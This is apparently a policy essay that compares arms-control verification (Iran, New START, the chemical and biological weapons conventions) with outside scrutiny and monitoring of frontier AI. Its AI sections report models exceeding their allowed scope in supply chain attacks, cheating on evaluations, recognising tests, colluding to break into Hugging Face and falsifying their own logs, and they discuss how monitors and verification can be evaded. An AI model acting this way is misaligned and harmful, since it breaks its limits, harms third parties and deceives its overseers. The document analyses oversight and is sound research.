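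Iran's secret nuclear programme, which began in the late 1990s or early 2000s, shows both the limits and the value of this arrangement. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed the programme in 2002. The IAEA then inspected, found that Iran had violated its obligations, and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions and negotiations followed. The opposition group wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, so other states had good reason to doubt its word, but rival powers were willing to act on the inspectors' finding. Ma describes a similar process for labour complaints.

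Besides its failure to detect in Iran, the agency missed prohibited work in Iraq before 1991. Governments later agreed on the Additional Protocol, which supplements the agency's inspection agreements. In North Korea in 1992 and 1993, however, the inspectors' own sampling produced revealing evidence. The Iran case alone is therefore a poor guide to how often the agency finds what a government hides.

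The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has strong formal powers. It inspects declared stocks and oversees their destruction. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of another, which can begin within 12 hours of notice, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, Syria used chemical weapons and failed to comply with the organisation's inspections. It lost some of its rights and privileges as a member, which was probably a minor penalty for a government fighting for survival in a civil war.

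Inspectors who start from a state's own declaration also have trouble finding what the state left out. In its reports, the United States mentioned allegations of a new Russian nerve agent as early as 1993, and called Russia's chemical declarations incomplete in 2003 and 2005. By 2010 it said only that it could not tell whether they were complete. In March 2018 a nerve agent of this type was used in an attempted assassination in Britain, and the United States concluded that Russia still had an undeclared programme. These are a rival government's judgements, but if they are right, Russia kept the programme for more than twenty years after the allegations first appeared, despite belonging to a treaty with an international inspectorate.

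### The 2015 Iran deal

Under the 2015 deal with six powers (the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal included both joint review, through a Joint Commission of the parties, and third-party monitoring, through extensive IAEA inspections.

The Iran nuclear deal took effect in 2016, and the IAEA reported that Iran was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018. The Trump administration objected that the deal's nuclear limits were too weak and that it did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles or address Iran's part in regional conflicts. Iran kept complying at first, but complied less as American sanctions became harsher. UN sanctions returned in 2025, removing more of the relief Iran had received for accepting the limits.

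On the available evidence, monitoring did not fail in the years before the American withdrawal. The violations came after one party had left, so they did not result from a failure to detect cheating or respond to it. Review clauses can do little when a government has decided that the terms themselves are bad.

Critics also argued that Iran might be running a secret programme despite the inspections. A clean report leaves more doubt among people who were more suspicious to begin with. Suppose inspectors would find a secret programme half the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean report, a government that had put the chance of a secret programme at 20% should lower it to 11%, while one that had put it at 60% should lower it only to 43%. The second government may well still think the risk is too high, even though both have read the report correctly. Iran's earlier concealment gave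 its critics a reason to start from a high estimate.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate and no formal verification procedure. Its members meet at review conferences and deal with suspicions by consulting each other. The Soviet Union belonged to the convention but secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the convention failed to detect the violation.

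The convention did fail in this respect, but at least one member had strong suspicions. According to Ford, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union in 1984 of maintaining an offensive programme. It had also concluded that a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk came from a Soviet biological weapons facility. In the late 1980s the Soviet government began to offer a few more details about the outbreak. The convention had no way to test the accusation and produce a finding that other governments would trust.

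Inspectors might have struggled too, because much of the research can serve either medicine or weapons. In 2010 the United States reported that Russian organisations were still doing such dual-use work. It saw no indication that the purpose was illegal, but was unsure whether Russia had met its obligations. The United States also rejected a proposed verification method for the convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting information.

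### Detection and response compared

The table sets out the violations whose timing is reasonably clear.

| Violation | When it began | Who raised it, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | By 1979, on the American account | United States, by 1984; later defectors | No inspection procedure to test the accusation |
| Iran's secret nuclear programme | Late 1990s or early 2000s | Opposition group, 2002; then the IAEA | UN sanctions and the 2015 deal |
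| Russia's INF missile | Flight tests from 2008 | United States, 2013 | American withdrawal in 2019 |
| Russia's refusal of New START inspections | August 2022 | United States, formally in January 2023 | Both sides stopped sharing data; treaty expired in 2026 |

In the three cases of hidden weapons work, the first warning came from national intelligence, defectors or a political opponent. In Iran, treaty inspectors made a difference by confirming the accusation. The Soviet case had no inspectors, and the accusation did not lead to a comparable collective response.

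That contrast is the best argument in these records for an outside agency, but the difference in power between the two states could explain it just as well. The Soviet Union was a permanent member of the Security Council and could have vetoed any sanctions, while Iran could not. An IAEA-style finding against the Soviet Union might have persuaded more governments without making them any more able to act on it.

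Penalties seem to have worked best when the violator wanted something the other side could withhold. The United States refused to conclude further strategic arms treaties until the Soviet Union dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Moscow wanted those treaties, and by 1991 it had begun to dismantle the radar. By contrast, in 2023 Russia did not value the New START data exchange enough to change its policy on Ukraine.

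Ford is more pessimistic, arguing that Moscow keeps its agreements when relations are good but disregards some of them when relations are hostile, which is when arms control matters most. His evidence partly contradicts this. Russia complied with New START for years after relations had worsened, including several years when the United States was publicly accusing it over the INF missile. States can comply with an agreement despite hostile relations, but hostility can stop a joint commission from meeting.

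### What chosen cases cannot prove

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people write more about agreements that collapse than about agreements that work. If inspectors cut the failure rate from 40% to 20%, and 200 agreements had inspectors while 50 did not, 40 agreements with inspectors would fail and 20 without. Someone who studied only the failures might conclude that inspectors do harm.

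The record omits undiscovered violations, so nobody can calculate what share monitors detect. The average detection delay in known cases may also understate the true average, if the best-hidden programmes are never discovered.

Much of the evidence on Russia comes from the US government, which had its own interests in these disputes and kept some of its information classified. Russia denied violating the INF Treaty and accused the United States of violating both that treaty and New START. Russia's refusal to admit inspectors is not in doubt, but outsiders can't check every claim about missile tests or warheads.

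The cases also do not isolate the effect of a review or monitoring clause. New START comes closest, because inspections stopped while the numerical limits stayed the same. But a major war began in the same year that Russia refused to let inspectors back in, and Russia had its own reasons to keep roughly to the limits. A few cases can refute the claim that good monitoring is enough to keep an agreement from failing, but they cannot show how many agreements would have failed sooner without it.

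## What outside scrutiny of frontier AI has shown so far

No treaty appears to provide for monitoring of frontier AI yet, so there is no record comparable to those of New START or the Iran deal. Outside scrutiny of AI developers is either voluntary or based on domestic law. Government institutes test models, nonprofits have investigated incidents, and since October 2026 a few outside evaluators have worked inside the companies. Nearly all of this scrutiny depends on developers who agreed to it and were dealing with their own or a friendly government. It is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can learn once a developer lets them in than of whether a rival would let them in.

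### Testing by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of their first joint test, a pre-release evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 36% of the apprentice-level cyber tasks, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The American institute had access under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

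Two years later, AISI was testing whether models could break into a whole simulated company. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken control of a well-defended network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives three reasons for caution: no security staff were defending the network, AISI had turned off one important protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. The result is good evidence of a large rise in capability, but it does not show that the models could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

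AISI's September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra examined how the model behaved when told to stay within limits. AISI tested it in a simulation before its public release, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for the still older GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then made the limits more explicit,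 but the model still occasionally carried out a full attack.

AISI had access to the models before release but published its findings afterwards. OpenAI's own safety documentation, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), appeared on 3 September, and AISI's report followed 25 days later. AISI published its December results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI may have warned OpenAI privately before either release, and it showed the British prime minister the December findings before publishing them. But another government relying on the published reports would have learned of the results too late to object to either release.

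In response to the December results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their risks. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. Those safeguards affect what customers can do with the model, but they matter less for an agreement between rivals, because a developer can switch them off.

Developers act on findings when they want the problem fixed. In 2025 the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a system that acts on websites for its user. An attack that exploited them succeeded about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) presents such work as voluntary cooperation that made its products more secure. Chayes and Chayes would expect review to work this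 way, but this was an easy case because the flaws endangered OpenAI's own customers.

Testing also creates risks. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI described the behaviour as sustained and new. An OpenAI model was responsible for two of the unsanctioned actions. According to OpenAI, AISI had given the agents live internet access without explicit instructions on how they could use it. AISI accepts that this may have caused the behaviour. Attackers also stole an access key from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and later probed its systems, although METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A developer or government that wanted to keep evaluators out could cite such incidents, sometimes as a pretext and sometimes out of real concern.

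### Why two testers may disagree

If several governments have to accept a test result, they first need to agree on how to run the test. The international network of AI safety institutes has practised this. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, met in Seoul in July 2026 and was still working out best practice.

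AISI's research suggests two reasons why competent testers could get different results from the same model. One is the cap that evaluators usually put on an agent's computing power. AISI found that raising it changes which tasks agents can solve and even how fast the leading models appear to be improving. The other is cheating by models, which AISI found in all of its cyber evaluations.

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks but cheats on 20 of those. A tester who counts every pass reports 70%, one who counts cheating as failure reports 50%, and one who discards the 20 tasks reports 50 out of 80, or about 63%. If an agreement required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 60%, a developer without them would violate it under the first and third methods but comply under the second. Each method is defensible, because a model that cheats ingeniously may be more dangerous even though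 it has not shown the skill under test. In the detection model, this ambiguity raises the rate of false alarms (q), and repeating the test would not remove it. The parties would have to choose a scoring rule in advance.

Like satellite monitoring, testing a model that anyone can download requires no cooperation from the other side. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. This approach works only for models that developers choose to publish.

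### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, whereas a missile carries the same number of warheads whether or not an inspector is present. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions that Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, found evidence of this in joint work with OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told evaluators that it thought they were testing it and asked them to be honest about it. G4Media's *Cred că mă testați* reports that the model showed such awareness in about 13% of automated tests. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier models might have recognised tests and played along.

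A model's ability to recognise tests can bias the results in either direction. Suppose a model would break its rules in 20% of ordinary tasks and recognises half of the tests. If it never breaks the rules in tests it recognises, the measured rate will be 10%. If it instead treats recognised simulations as games and breaks the rules in 40% of them, the measured rate will be 30%. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its findings on GPT-6 Astra, and the published rates do not show whether it made them too high or too low. The findings are still a serious warning, because AISI's review of transcripts and earlier incidents suggested that the model might attempt the same attacks outside a simulation.

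Safety evaluations therefore show more reliably that a model can do something dangerous than that it will not. One completed attack establishes that the model can carry it out under the test conditions, but a hundred runs without one may mean that the model is safe, that it recognised the test, or that the tester gave it too little computing power. When OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card, it similarly noted that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

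### What a test before release cannot cover

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this access comes too late and is too narrow. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it, and much of the danger depends on its internal procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. A developer could pass every test of its released products while breaking an agreement in its own data centres.

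Reviewers can learn more about procedures from documents and interviews. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of its models in 2025, the company gave it internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. In a similar review in 2026, METR could read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Such access is much better than relying on a published self-report, but a reviewer who depends on the company's answers could still miss something the company was determined to hide.

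### The Hugging Face investigation

The most detailed outside investigation so far concerned an attack in July 2026. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each AI agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw. It had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified, and some looked for a way to cheat. About 1,200 agents found that they could exchange messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how OpenAI would score the test. The first public warning again came from the victim, when Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents were responsible.

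Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, sixteen days after the period they were to examine ended, and published their findings on 26 August. That is fast compared with the five years that passed before the United States confronted Russia over its INF missile, but the agents had gone from their first message to the attack in less than three days.

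The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They interviewed nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from the message board. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added nearly 1,200, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. To test whether this set was complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity.

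Cross-checking two data sets helps catch selective disclosure, because a developer that withheld some agents' records would leave messages that nobody could trace. Cross-checking would not catch a developer that removed the same agents from both sets. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either. OpenAI had not meant the model for public use, so a test before release would not have covered it.

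Further difficulties have few parallels in arms control. Some of the agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such alterations. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments but could not rule out subtler ones. An inspector of AI systems may therefore receive false records even from a developer that is trying to be honest.

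The volume of material also forced the investigators to rely on AI to read it. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. They had no evidence that the analysis was deliberately deceptive, but were not confident that they would have detected deception. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, so they were more financially independent than Gujarat's auditors under the old system, but they depended on the company's own model to investigate it.

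OpenAI also controlled much of the scope. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the company's safeguards and its plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the basic terms of the investigation. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

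METR had set out a broader plan for such investigations in July. According to The Decoder, the plan also called for outsiders to find out whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR thought this could take weeks or months and would require deep access. The August report answered many questions about what happened, but not the ones another government would most want answered before trusting OpenAI to prevent a repetition.

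The investigators could not impose a penalty. California has since sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one side's allegation, but the lawsuit illustrates that a domestic government can impose consequences for conduct that a voluntary investigator can only describe.

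### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, after details of the attack had become public, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei also said that these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. On 29 September the leaders of several large American developers signed the voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that developers still have considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what they can tell the public. Mandatory audits, of the kind associated with Illinois's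 Senate Bill 315, could reduce that control.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about what the evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over this, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets to competitors. One proposal would have stopped a person embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This might protect secrets, but it would also make companies harder to compare. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports.

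The table compares four arrangements, beginning with a pilot that predates the promises.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One researcher each, escorted on site; internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary only; OpenAI could make redactions that the evaluators could not disclose |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
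| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people with company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Six people; agreed claims, models and periods; employees approved by OpenAI | Own conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence published in support |

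CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI used to watch its own agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The pilot is the best evidence so far that working inside a company lets outsiders find problems they could hardly have found by testing a finished model. It also shows how little of what they find may reach anyone else, since the public summary appeared more than two months after the work ended.

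METR's arrangement with Anthropic came 33 days after the September promise and seems to fulfil most of it. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists exceptions, including customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. The right to dispute a redaction in public is valuable because other parties can at least learn that the evaluator and the company disagree about what the company concealed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the general approach as sharing sensitive evidence with evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. The IMF has long reviewed its members' finances in a similar way. Other governments would have to trust METR's judgement without seeing all the evidence behind it, and they had no say in choosing METR.

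OpenAI's programme is more limited. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will assess OpenAI's largest current training run of a particular kind, for example, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's promise. A critic interviewed for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

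OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has also agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable to the company. The clause is sensible but would be hard for evaluators to enforce, because OpenAI may still withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and evaluators who have not seen a document cannot easily tell why it was withheld.

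Restrictions on talking to staff may matter more than they seem, because Ma's research on labour rights suggests that a monitor learns most when people who know about violations can report them directly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that. Whoever is right, other employees may now be less willing to speak to an evaluator.

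How evaluators should be paid is also unsettled. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the company they assess. The Gujarat experiment supports their concern. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which gives it more room to refuse unfavourable terms. But most evaluators are small, and the developers decide which evaluators to admit.

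It is too early to know whether embedded evaluators change how developers behave. Most have only just started, and the pilot's main result was a list of flaws that OpenAI had its own reasons to fix. A harder test would be a finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to keep training or using. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if such findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Neither company appears to have agreed to stop anything automatically if an evaluator reports a serious problem.

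## Designing review and monitoring for an agreement on frontier AI

METR, Apollo Research and the other evaluators working inside American AI companies are there at the companies' invitation. An agreement between governments could require companies to grant such access, but it would also have to cover developers in rival states. So far, governments have agreed on little that anyone could monitor.

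### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Parties to its Framework Convention promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Each must report on its own measures within two years of joining and periodically after that. The convention gives no outsider a right to inspect a developer, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States was among the first signatories, but China was not. In Ma's study of labour rights, regular reporting led to better laws but no clear change in practice, and the convention's design may have similar effects.

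The United States and China have also held direct talks. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Later that year, the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in further talks until spring 2026, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both countries.

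The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI under the current US administration in September 2026, as part of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese commerce ministry's account. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which describe the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

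Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet. After the Shenzhen summit the following week, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue.

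The parties have promised to meet again within about two months, which resembles an early joint review, but they have not yet accepted obligations that a review could check. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). That seems right for limits on development, but the incident channel is much closer to existing, and its rules are not yet settled.

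### What a monitor would have to observe

An agreement on frontier AI could limit training, require safety evaluations or require governments to report incidents. Each obligation calls for different evidence.

An agreement might forbid any party to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. To check compliance, a monitor would have to find out where the relevant chips are and what they have been used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into checking declared uses of chips and looking for undeclared ones. For declared uses, the monitor checks that the developer produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and that these have the required properties. For undeclared uses, the monitor checks that known data centres have no unexplained activity and that nobody has hidden other data centres or large collections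 of chips.

To verify a required safety evaluation, the monitor has to know that the testers received the same model the developer uses, that both sides followed the agreed method, and that the result meets the agreed standard. Even then, the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That is a sensible subject, but a duty that starts at release would not cover models used only internally, such as the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

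A monitor of incident notification has to learn about incidents that a party did not report. If an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital, the hospital can report the break-in, but if the developer stops the agent inside its own network, probably only the developer's employees or embedded evaluators will know. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

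| Obligation | What the monitor must establish | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Where the chips are and what they computed | Hidden chips, or a training run spread over many small sites |
| Safety evaluation | That testers examined the right model by the agreed method | A model that behaves differently in tests, or one in internal use only |
| Incident notification | What happened and when the party knew about it | Incidents that harmed nobody outside the developer |

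Notification is the easiest of these to start with because it does not require giving foreign inspectors access to chips or models. It could also prevent a dangerous false alarm. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and an early warning with technical details could help it judge correctly. Notification is much less useful for deliberate attacks, because the responsible government would have a strong reason to deny them.

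玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the rules for reporting incidents should settle which ones to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government does not report. When the deadline starts also matters. If a government has 72 hours from when its developer confirms an incident, the developer can delay the report by investigating slowly. Counting from the first good reason to suspect an incident would reduce the incentive to investigate slowly, though the parties may then argue about when the suspicion began.

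### Finding the chips

Most proposals for verifying a limit on training start with chips, because frontier developers need thousands of specialised ones and only a few companies can make them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Training methods increasingly let developers split a training run across distant sites, so a violator might avoid building one large, conspicuous facility.

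The low-technology method could begin immediately if governments allowed it. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They would then track new chips from the factory. The weak point is the first count. If a country owned two million relevant chips and omitted 2% from its declaration, it would have 40,000 undeclared chips. That is enough for large-scale use, which Baker and colleagues define as starting in the thousands of chips.

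A more advanced method would verify roughly where each chip is. A server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,500 kilometres. A chip can appear farther away by delaying its reply, but not closer. However, someone who extracted the key could use it in one place while the chip worked in another. Scher and Thiergart therefore think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this method can be reliable.

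### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can compare the work that a data centre declares with the work its chips could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors confirm 6.8 million hours of declared work. A forbidden training run that needed a million hours could not fit into the 400,000 unconfirmed hours. But it could be spread over three such months, or across three such sites in one month, so inspectors would have to add up the unconfirmed hours over time and across the country.

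Inspectors could check the declared work by re-running a random sample of it on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. This works best against large violations. If each segment of work has a 5% chance of being checked, inspectors have a 92% chance of re-running at least one of 50 falsely declared segments. They would still need to account for small differences between runs of the same AI program, and to deal with programs written to pass the check while doing something else.

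Another method limits how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. For example, inspectors could let 128 chips communicate freely with each other but allow only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text requires little data, but it could not efficiently exchange the large updates needed to train a model across several groups. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this approach especially promising, although training methods that need less communication could make it less effective.

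One proposal for safety evaluations is to test the model in a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. This would let the developer keep the model secret and the tester keep the test secret, and a digital fingerprint could show whether the developer later deployed the same model. However, current chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government.

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

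| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and may need to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined compare traffic between chips with declared uses | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar sensors estimate total use, and trusted computers re-run some of the work | Needs new sensors and separate trusted computers |
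| Whistleblower programmes | Staff confidentially report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted messages and other sources | Other states may be unable to check the findings |

The last three layers need little new technology, but the first three still depend on unsolved engineering problems. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods they examined need years of research. The working paper by Baker and colleagues draws on published work and 18 expert interviews, and had no formal peer review. These proposals are therefore informed engineering judgements that no rival states have tested on each other.

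### Why more layers may not be enough

With several layers, a violator would have to evade all of them to escape detection. If each caught 30% of violations independently, three layers would catch 66% and six would catch 88%. But the layers may fail together, since a government that can keep its engineers from contacting a whistleblower programme can probably also prepare them for interviews.

False alarms also add up. If each layer wrongly suspected a complying state 2% of the time, three layers would produce false suspicions 6% of the time and six would produce them 11% of the time. In the detection model, with a discount factor of 0.9 and cooperation ending after any suspicion, cooperation could withstand a temptation to cheat worth about 3.5 periods of benefit with three layers and 3.4 with six. If a joint review could clear three quarters of the false suspicions without clearing any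 guilty state, the limit with six layers would rise to about 6 periods. Technical monitoring and joint review may therefore be more useful together than either alone.

A paper from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, which studies disarmament, proposes an inspectorate for AI. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes a global network that would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites and respond to anomalies or requests from member states. Some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments are often unwilling to accuse a state that has a powerful ally.

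Automatic triggers address that political problem well, but they need to be very accurate. If the network monitored 1,000 data centres and wrongly flagged 1% of them each month, it would trigger 120 unnecessary inspections a year. Even if it also caught two real violations, more than 98% of the inspections would find nothing. The first response to an anomaly should probably be a confidential request for an explanation, followed by a visit if the answer is inadequate.

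### Who should monitor

Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Under bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and inspectors from an international institution were used in about 5%. Under multilateral treaties, institutional inspectors were used in 47%. These figures show what states have accepted, but not which inspectors worked best. They fit Dai's point about the number of parties and suggest that an agreement between the United States and China would begin with the parties' own inspectors.

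| Candidate | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| New treaty body | The parties can design its powers and staff for AI | It could take years to set up |
| IAEA | It has experienced inspectors and a route to the Security Council | Its expertise is in nuclear material |
| Network of AI institutes | Its members already test models and compare methods | The institutes belong to governments, and China was not a founding member |
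| Neutral state | It could host inspectors and computers that both rivals use | It may depend on one rival for chips, trade or protection |
| Private evaluators | Some have worked inside frontier developers | They rely on developers for access, and most of the experienced ones are American or British |

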